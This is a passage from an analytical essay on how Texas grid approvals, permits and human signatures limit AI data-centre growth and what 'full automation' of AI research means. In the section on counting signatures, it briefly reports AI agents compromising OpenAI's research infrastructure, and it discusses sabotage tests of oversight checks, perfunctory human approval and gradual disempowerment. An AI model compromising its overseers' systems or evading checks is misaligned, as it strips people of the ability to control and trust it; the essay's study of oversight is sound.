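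Reviewers are harder to find. ERCOT's old process suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Under the new process, each developer has to submit a computer model of how its site will behave on the grid, and ERCOT could not check them all by its deadline of 7 August. Only about 18 per cent of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable the first time. The other developers had 24 days to fix theirs or drop out. Software that caught those errors before filing would save time for both developers and ERCOT.

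Preparing documents faster matters most just before a deadline. ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero entry rules. It does not plan to advance two from developers who missed the deadline for their models, or 21 from developers without a qualifying study. Projects that miss the batch wait for the next one, which might start in June 2027, according to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial tracker. Being a day late can therefore delay a project by most of a year. In the schedule above, preparing documents instantly saves one month, but it could save eleven for a developer that would otherwise miss the deadline.

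Waiting costs the most once a site is ready to run. When the audit began, 17 large loads had passed every ERCOT step except the final approval to switch on. Their combined demand will eventually reach 6,608 megawatts. These projects can't start until they are approved, so each month of audit delays them by a month. Cleanview estimated revenue of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a finished 1-gigawatt campus would lose about $4 billion in four and a half months.

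Most projects in the queue are far from finished, so the average loss is much smaller. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports that energy researchers at BNEF warned the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread over 49.8 gigawatts, that is about $300 million per gigawatt.

### When a delay becomes a limit on growth

Suppose a company's computing capacity doubles every ten months, and its state introduces a 12-month wait for approvals. If the company can have several requests pending at once, each site opens a year later than it would have, but capacity still doubles every ten months. The company's capacity therefore stays at about 44 per cent of what it would have been without the wait. A company that can predict its needs a year further ahead can file earlier and avoid this loss.

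Approval times limit the growth rate if the company can't request the next site until officials have approved the last. If each approval takes 12 months and each new site doubles total capacity, capacity can at most double each year. Cutting the wait to six months would let it quadruple. In general, if each round multiplies capacity by *m* and takes *W* years, capacity can grow by a factor of at most *m*^(1/*W*) a year.

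The limit is tighter still if the company has to finish each campus before making the next request. If each round takes 30 months and doubles total capacity, growth could not exceed about 1.3-fold a year. Doubling every ten months would require each campus to multiply the company's total capacity by eight. Epoch AI's argument about lead times has the same structure, except that it is investors who insist on seeing the previous result.

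The leading developers do not seem to build one site at a time. Before OpenAI's partners had finished the Abilene site, they were working on a 2-gigawatt site in nearby Shackelford County, which Epoch AI expects to be complete in late 2028. OpenAI also has sites at various stages in New Mexico, Michigan and elsewhere. For a company with that many requests open, a longer wait mostly means a later start. A smaller developer, which needs income from its first campus to pay for its second, is closer to the one-at-a-time case.

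A ceiling on total approved megawatts slows growth more than either. If a state with 2 gigawatts of AI data centres approves another 2 each year, capacity grows by 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. If the state instead caps the total at 10 gigawatts, an industry that doubles its capacity every ten months reaches the cap in under two years and then stops adding power. Earlier filing and faster review don't help at that point, though developers could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which suggests that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year.

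Texas has no such ceiling in law, but the grid may impose one. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* counted about 410 gigawatts of requests in March 2026, of which ERCOT had approved 9.0 gigawatts to switch on. The low approval rate is weak evidence of a cap, because many requests were new and many of the projects will never be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so about a quarter of the planned power would be used. About 90 per cent of the 474 gigawatts in ERCOT's August queue was for data centres. A quarter of those data-centre requests is about 107 gigawatts, which is still more than the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts. Someone would have to build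 the power stations and lines to supply it, or officials would have to choose which projects to refuse.

### Which assumptions matter most

For the example campus, deciding to build during the study saves ten months, compared with one month from producing documents instantly. Equipment delays could also matter more than the paperwork. If the transformers took three years, as Anthropic estimated in 2025 for some American-made grid components, the campus could not run fully on grid power before month 37, whatever ERCOT decided. A new transmission line could take even longer, since ERCOT's plan for new lines was not due until autumn 2027.

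The 29 months allowed for construction may be too long. Crusoe built Abilene in two phases and announced in March 2025 that it had started the second, which covered six of the eight buildings. That phase took about 20 months. If the developer of the example campus started all eight buildings together and kept to that pace, it would finish in month 21. Grid power might then arrive last, especially after the audit, and ERCOT's decisions would be on the critical path unless the developer had enough gas turbines for the whole site.

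The data on real sites cover construction better than the steps before it. Epoch AI starts timing a project when satellite images or local permits show that work has begun, so it doesn't count the time developers spend finding land, negotiating with utilities or waiting for a zoning vote. For some sites, it assumes a building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished. Its power figures are also approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, while another Epoch AI page lists it at 1,246.

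To properly measure how much the human steps delay projects, a researcher would need four dates for each one: when the developer first asked for power, when it filed a complete application, when officials decided, and when the site could otherwise have opened. ERCOT and the utilities must already have most of the first three. The fourth is harder because someone has to judge what the builders were really waiting for. The researcher would also need data on projects that failed. A campus that a council voted down, as in San Marcos, never reaches land clearing, so it is missing from the data on construction times.

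## Does a required signature count against full automation?

Signing 300 documents for the example campus adds only hours to a project that takes years, but the project can't lawfully go ahead without an officer's signatures. Whether AI development could still count as fully automated depends on whether the definition removes only the researchers, as some do, or everyone on Earth, as others do.

### Dismissing the researchers

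Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In January 2026 she proposed a test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines the leading AI company firing all its "members of technical staff", the usual job title for researchers and engineers. If the company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent, AI research and development counts as almost fully automated. For example, a company whose score would have risen by 20 points in a year passes if the score still rises by more than 15.

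Cotra called the 25 per cent threshold arbitrary. She gave the leading company a 10 per cent chance of passing the test by the end of 2026, and thought that in January progress would have mostly stopped without the staff. She imagined a company that passed as one where human researchers set broad goals for thousands of AI agents. That doesn't fit well with a test in which the researchers have been fired, though a chief executive could presumably set such broad goals.

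The company's lawyers, buyers and officers keep their jobs, so it could pass a test for full automation while people still sign every permit and contract. At a site like Abilene, many of the signatories work for other companies anyway.

Waiting for officials doesn't count against the company either, because it would wait just as long with its researchers as without them. Long waits might even make the test easier to pass. If chips are so scarce that researchers spend much of their time waiting to run experiments, firing them would slow progress less. But scarce chips also make it more important to choose the right experiments, so firing researchers could slow progress more if people still choose better than the AI.

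### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pointed out that a change of definition can easily double or triple a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. She described three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** work continues without humans, however slowly. Farming has never reached this point, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm.
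- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

The two slowdowns that define parity don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose AI research would slow by 60 per cent without people and by 80 per cent without AI. It would then be past parity but still fail the 25 per cent test, which Cotra places somewhat beyond parity.

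A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how far away parity is. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. At parity, the figure would be 100 per cent. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may be biased about the value of their own profession.

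Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

The Texas campus and the officers who sign for it are both part of AI production. Suppose robots and software could do all the physical work, but the law stayed the same and no human in the sector could act. Existing factories and power plants could mostly keep running under their existing permits, so chip output that year might hardly fall. However, nobody could swear to ERCOT's form for a new campus. AI production would have reached adequacy if measured by current output, but perhaps not if measured by new grid-connected capacity in Texas.

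Cotra probably doesn't mean her milestones to depend on permits. She thinks supremacy in AI production would imply supremacy at any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or generating energy. An alien could see that a power plant was running without knowing whether it had a permit. Similarly, if a chess tournament required a human to move the pieces for a computer, the computer would forfeit without one, but that wouldn't show it played badly.

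### Removing every human

Another Planned Obsolescence post, also from January, defines "self-sufficient AI" as a group of AI systems, together with their chips, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to repair what they already had, mine quartz, make new chips and build more power plants.

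*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra gave a 2.5 per cent chance that AI would no longer need humans by the end of 2026, but thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks it might never happen.

If every human died, no ERCOT staff, permit officials or judges would be left to refuse the campus a permit, fine it or enforce its contracts. The test therefore measures what AI systems can do and what equipment they already control, not what the law lets them do. Cotra includes the equipment on purpose, because an AI system might know how to maintain a power plant but still fail if people had always done the work and there were no robots on site.

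Laws can still affect the result indirectly. If a law requires human crews on freight trains, railways have less reason to build trains that software can drive. The law would end with the humans, but the trains would still lack the controls. A rule that only requires a signature has no such effect, because a transformer is the same whoever signed the order. (Cotra expects regulation to delay automation within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, a view that comes up in the discussion of whether legal steps cap automation.)

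### Where others draw the line

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. Full automation means that AI systems drive the entire process. Buying or renting computing hardware, raising money and managing offices are outside the core of that process.

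Full automation has no neat boundary, because it includes designing and manufacturing better chips. The report also describes a future in which AI never achieves full automation because it can't take over some tasks, such as operating data centres. So needing technicians to run a data centre campus might count against full automation, while needing an officer to obtain its permits would not.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D more narrowly. It divides the work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It excludes obtaining computing power, and its count of researchers leaves out business, operational and legal staff.

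One of their measures is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, which should rise as AI replaces paid staff. They also mention a broader version, which would test whether AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. That version would include the campus and its signatories, but the signatories' work would barely affect the result. At an illustrative $200 an hour, 300 hours of reading and signing costs $60,000, or about $2 for every $1 million spent on the $32 billion campus. A measure based on cost can't show that the campus legally can't go ahead without those hours.

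OpenAI has set two goals for automating its research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved the first, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, due by March 2028. A system could meet either goal even if a person approved every experiment. Neither goal includes obtaining computing power, although OpenAI expects a shortage of it to limit progress.

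OpenAI classified what its agents do using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It includes keeping computer clusters running, but no phase covers finding a site or signing a power contract.

Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI completes most of the task while a human supervises and approves the output. At level 5, humans have little or no involvement. A task could therefore move from 4 towards 5 because the person approving the output had stopped reading it, even if the AI had not improved.

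Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March, according to company figures reported by EconoTimes. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures also don't cover who chose the tasks or decided what to do with the results. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

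### Reporting work, decisions and legal acts separately

A company that claims to have automated its research or data centre construction could make the claim much clearer by separately reporting the share of the work that AI does, the decisions that AI makes, and the acts that the law requires a human to perform.

Some of this information already exists. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of the total hours. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's. For decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendations without significant changes. For legal acts, the record would need to list each one, the rule that requires it and who has to perform it. Decisions by outside officials,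 such as zoning votes, should go in a separate list because the company can't hand them to its AI.

Suppose AI drafts all 300 documents for the campus, a job that would have taken people 6,000 hours. In the first case below, an officer spends an hour on each document and rejects 12 of them. In the second, the officer signs all of them, one a minute. In the third, the law no longer requires a signature and the company doesn't ask for one.

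| | Officer studies and sometimes refuses | Officer always signs | No signature required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI does | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Who makes the decisions | The officer | AI, in practice | AI |
| Acts a human must perform by law | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The AI is equally capable in all three cases. If any required signature ruled out full automation, the first two cases would both be labeled "not fully automated". But the second is much closer to the third than to the first, because only the first officer is likely to stop a bad application.

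In real companies, the first two cases can be hard to tell apart. If an officer never rejects anything, the officer may be careless, or the software may never be wrong. Company rules don't show which is true, because a human approval that looks important on paper may be perfunctory in practice, as Chan and colleagues note.

The company could test whether the officer is making real decisions by adding ten documents with known errors to the pile. The officer is making real decisions if they catch nine of the ten, but not if they catch none. Chan and colleagues propose a similar experiment for research, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage the work and measures how often its checks catch the attempt.

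### The case for and against counting the signature

The best reason to count a required signature is that the signer may be able to stop a project. OpenAI used a similar power in July 2026 when it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. By then the agents were running for more hours than the researchers were working, so a report that measured only the agents' share of the work would not have shown how much control people still had.

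No law required a signature before that training could continue, so OpenAI's managers could have decided differently. A legal requirement is stronger because the company can't abolish it, although it may be able to replace an officer who refuses to sign.

Stopping one project doesn't necessarily stop the research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Similarly, if a campus officer refuses to sign, the chips might just go to another site.

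The main reason not to count the signature is that the requirement doesn't measure what the AI can do. If a legislature repealed it, the company might qualify as fully automated even though its AI was no more capable. The same system could also count as automated in one state but not in another. A forecaster would learn little from either difference about how fast AI will improve.

That objection is convincing for any definition meant to measure capability or speed. A definition meant to measure human control should count a signature only if the signer understands the document and can refuse to sign it without the company finding someone else who will. The 300 signatures of the officer who always signs would not count under either definition, even though the law requires them all.

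## Do legal steps cap automation whatever AI can do?

A council can stop a campus by refusing to rezone the land, and a governor can halt approvals across a state. As AI systems take over the work around these decisions, the decisions themselves might permanently limit what developers can build, or might only delay them briefly.

### The slowest essential task

Rinehart expects legal steps to place a lasting limit on automation. He starts from a thought experiment by Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer and the courts become fairer and more efficient. Rinehart points out that a human lawyer would still have to file motions. He also cites research that attributed lawyers' advantage more to their skill with procedures and institutions than to their abstract knowledge of the law. He adds that about a fifth of all jobs require formal certification.

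The economist Eli Dourado has made a similar case about the whole economy. He argued that politics and regulation hold back each of four large sectors (housing, energy, transport and health) more than a lack of technology does. He once expected the internet to break estate agents' hold on the housing market, but it didn't. The cost of a clinical trial rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient during decades when computers improved enormously. Two of his obstacles, land-use rules and slow approval of energy projects, are also the first that a data centre developer meets.

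Economists have explained how one slow activity can hold back the rest. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it ever did, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods, which get cheaper to make every year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. They showed that when one task can't easily replace another, growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however fast the others get.

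Suppose new computing capacity needs chips, buildings, power plants and permits in fixed proportions, and a state has enough of each to add 2 gigawatts a year. If AI makes chips, buildings and power plants ten times as plentiful, the state still adds only 2 gigawatts a year because permits haven't increased, and most of the extra supply is useless there. Permits limit computing less if developers can make up for them with something else, such as more efficient hardware. Computing per watt has been improving about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could get more than five times as much computing from the same approved power after five years.

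Permission also differs from a string quartet because governments can cheaply produce more of it by hiring reviewers or changing a rule. If it stays scarce, it is usually because officials or voters want it scarce. So the economists' argument explains what happens if permission is scarce, but it can't be used to predict whether permission will be scarce. Through the end of 2025, permission was not scarce enough to stop OpenAI's fleet from roughly tripling each year.

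Dourado could also be right about the economy and wrong about AI development. As a teenager he watched an online video at about one frame per second and decided the technology would never work. He now admits he was wrong about that, but still thinks online video has added little to economic growth. AI research could likewise become almost fully automated while housebuilding, railway construction and drug trials stay slow and national productivity figures barely change.

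### What an AI company can own

Cotra expects a much shorter delay. In Planned Obsolescence she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. The industry is more lightly regulated than businesses that serve consumers directly, and its culture favours new technology. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. She expects earlier AI systems to have taken over much of the work before more capable ones arrive, so companies can switch to the new systems quickly. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can do the supplier's job itself.

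She gave these reasons in a footnote and called the matter an open research problem. They are convincing for research, where the company employs the researchers and owns or rents the chips. They also apply to some of the physical supply chain. xAI avoided waiting for the grid by installing its own turbines in Southaven, and a company that can't get transformers could buy a factory that makes them.

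A utility is harder to take over. Global Infrastructure Partners and a Canadian pension fund agreed in May 2024 to buy Allete, which owns the utility Minnesota Power, and the state's regulators approved the sale 17 months later. The new owners then had to go back to the same regulators about prices and new lines. An AI company that bought a utility would get its engineers and wires, but would still need approval for most of what it wanted to do with them. It can't buy ERCOT, because ERCOT is a non-profit under state supervision.

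One company has come close to controlling a local government. In May 2025 people living around SpaceX's rocket site in south Texas, most of them employees or their relatives, voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase, and a SpaceX vice-president became its mayor. Few other places have so few voters and so many who work for the same company. SpaceX has since bought xAI. Starbase's officials could presumably zone land for a data centre quickly, but they couldn't issue its air permit or connect it to the grid.

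A couple of years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for approvals that run on a timetable. Even with the audit, ERCOT would delay the example campus by well under two years. The estimate is much less reliable for refusals, which have no end date. Cotra was also writing in January 2026, before Texas halted its approvals and data centres became an election issue.

### Progress on chips that already have power

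A developer needs no new permits to write better software for the chips it already has. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considers how far such improvements could go. The paper defines an "intelligence explosion" as a rapid rise in AI capabilities that AI itself drives, and describes three feedback loops, each with its own built-in delay.

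| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would speed up over time | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy on Earth |

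The last column measures effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and it deliberately leaves regulation and other human bottlenecks out of its odds.

Whether the software loop speeds up depends on how much improvement each doubling of research effort produces. Forethought quotes an estimate of 1.2 doublings of performance for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, a value of 1.2 means each doubling of performance takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes about two. At 0.8, each takes about 19 per cent longer, and the tenth takes more than two years. The range includes both cases, so the evidence doesn't establish that software could keep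 accelerating without new chips.

There is better evidence that AI has sped up research. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is a large gain, but a one-off doubling is different from a process that keeps getting faster. Researchers still need chips for their experiments, too.

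If software progress can accelerate by itself, the campus's permits will matter little while it does, because the developers with the most chips would pull ahead using sites that officials approved years earlier. In another of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress depends on new chips and factories. The human steps would then matter again, although much better AI would be handling everything else.

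In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the same group, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI's effect on the physical economy to begin with people working under AI direction. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and receive instructions in real time, while other AI systems plan the whole site. They multiply three rough gains: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about 10 times today's physical output.

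That first stage fits existing law well. An electrician who takes instructions from an AI system is still licensed, and a train still has its crew of two if an AI system supervises them. Laws that require people might slow the change very little until robots are ready to replace them. However, Davidson and Hadshar say the speed will depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt. They estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

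### Whether permissive countries would gain

Forethought thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the chips. If growth depends on factories and power plants, it expects countries such as China and Saudi Arabia to matter more, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought raises the possibility that authoritarian states could become industrially dominant even if they lose the race to build advanced AI.

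Good evidence on approval times is scarce. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report for 2020 compared how long it took to get construction permits for a standard warehouse and to connect one to the grid. The permits took 48 days in the United Arab Emirates, 81 in the United States and 111 in China. The grid connection took 7 days in the Emirates, 32 in China and about 90 in the United States. The World Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan. Even accurate warehouse figures would be a poor guide to approval times for a campus that uses thousands of times as much power.

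China's building record is more persuasive. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times as much as the United States, although much of it was solar and wind, which run only part of the time. But Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, as Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia illustrates, and more electricity can't fully make up for that restriction.

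The Gulf states also depend on US officials, who decide how many of the best chips their data centres can get, however quickly the local government approves the buildings. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The US Commerce Department did not authorise advanced Nvidia chips for G42, the Emirati company behind the project, until November 2025, and it capped the number at 35,000. That many chips would fill roughly 100 megawatts of capacity at the ratio of chips to power planned for Abilene.

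A government that can approve projects quickly can also stop them quickly. In April 2021 China had about 46 per cent of the world's bitcoin-mining power, according to researchers at Cambridge University. The government then banned mining, and by July China's recorded share had fallen to zero, although some miners carried on in secret. Much of the industry moved abroad, and by the end of August the United States had the largest share. The episode shows that a state can shut down a large computing industry within weeks, but also that much of the industry can move to countries that allow it, though an AI campus would be harder to relocate than bitcoin machines.

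### Whether the law will give way

Competition puts pressure on governments to relax their rules. American states already subsidise data centres through tax exemptions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas's exemption from sales tax will cost the state about $3.3 billion. If a foreign rival seemed to be overtaking the United States, officials would have a stronger reason to remove obstacles.

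The federal government can use emergency powers to speed up or override some legal steps. President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025. That April, the Interior Department announced that its longest environmental reviews for certain energy projects would take about 28 days, and it soon approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The Energy Secretary can also order power stations to keep running for up to 90 days at a time, which gives the grid more supply for new customers. But these powers mainly apply to federal decisions and existing power plants. They don't give a developer a city's consent. An appeal to national security also failed to persuade the judge in the Southaven case, at least in October.

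Voters moved in the other direction in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, and a Bloomberg report that only one town out of dozens had voted in favour of data centres. Ruddock counts votes in 13 states. She also reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages voting on charter amendments backed by a campaign against large data centres passed them, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion.

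State elections could matter far more than a small town's ban, which moves a data center campus only a few miles. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for pauses, and Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes new protections, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in Texas. If all of it had to go elsewhere, the other states would have to increase their own plans by a third.

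The effect of such a moratorium on the example campus would depend mostly on how long it lasted. The Texas legislature meets from January to the end of May 2027. A pause that began when Hinojosa took office and ended with the session would last about four and a half months, similar to the delay from Abbott's audit. If legislators reached no agreement, they would not meet again until January 2029 unless the governor called a special session. Hinojosa also wants data centre companies to hire skilled, licensed, union workers, which would add a human requirement to construction as well as to the paperwork.

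Congress is less likely to change the law quickly. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump can veto their bills. Londono expects the administration to want light regulation (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

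Federal agencies are trying to approve projects faster, while towns and some states are becoming more willing to refuse them. Faster federal approval doesn't make up for these refusals, because a campus may need permission at both levels. A developer building on federal land benefits from the faster reviews, but one that needs a rezoning vote in Ohio faces a greater risk of refusal. In the near term, local refusals look like the more serious limit, since faster reviews can't help a project that residents have voted to ban.

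### Legal steps as deliberate brakes

Some people in the AI industry want more legal steps. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

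Under his outline, a company would assess the risks each time it began training or internally deploying a new model at the frontier of capability. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

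These steps would apply to the software loop, which building permits can't control. They would also depend on what a company is training, whereas zoning votes and grid studies are the same for a dangerous training run as for a harmless one. Site permits are also a poor safety measure because they delay companies that wait for approval more than companies that build first, as xAI did.

Lifland (2026) modelled the effect for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland favours a longer wait,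 but would prefer to pause AI research immediately and seek an agreement with China.

Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times linked the difference to pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. In Lifland's model, the waits delay the automation of AI research by only about two weeks, perhaps because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

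The main objection from the administration's side is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's plan. He said that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 40 per cent for one with $50 million.

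The objection is strong if the rules cover every model. It is much weaker for the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness. A company seeking protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Still, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) fairly argues that a company in the lead should not set the pace for everyone else. An agency that relied on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks could end up letting Anthropic set that pace.

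Officials would also have to decide which risks are unacceptable, so permission to train would be discretionary, like an export licence. Lifland thinks disputes over those decisions are unavoidable because the science of assessing the risks is so immature. But he supports giving officials this power because the alternative is to let companies judge themselves.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human consent may lose its force once AI does the work. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems produce most of the wealth and do most of the administration, those refusals have less effect, even if people keep the same legal powers.

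Today, an engineer who refuses to seal the drawings for the campus withholds both a signature and the knowledge needed to correct the design. If AI did all the design work, the company would lose only the signature and could look for a more willing engineer. A legal veto would then depend on courts, regulators and voters being prepared to enforce it against a very rich industry. The November results are evidence that voters can still do this, but weaker evidence about a future in which few voters have jobs that the economy depends on.

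### What would settle the disagreements

People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about the law, so better benchmark results won't settle most of these questions. Some useful evidence could come as soon as the Texas legislature's 2027 session.

| Question | Observation that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| Do approvals only delay growth, or do they set a ceiling? | The power that American officials approve for data centres each year. If it levels off while serious requests keep rising, there is a ceiling. |
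| Can AI companies own their way around the steps? | How many of the gigawatt sites that open in 2027 and 2028 run lawfully on their own power, without a rezoning vote or a grid connection. |
| Can software progress accelerate without new sites? | Whether each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last at a developer whose number of chips stays about the same. |
| Do permissive countries gain? | The time from first application to first power for similar campuses in Texas, Abu Dhabi and China, with the wait for chips counted separately. |
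| Does competition loosen the law? | Whether a state that loses projects to its neighbours repeals its restrictions, or its neighbours copy them. |
| Can a legal brake hold? | What happens when a government first blocks a training run: whether the company obeys, and how soon someone else trains an equally capable model. |
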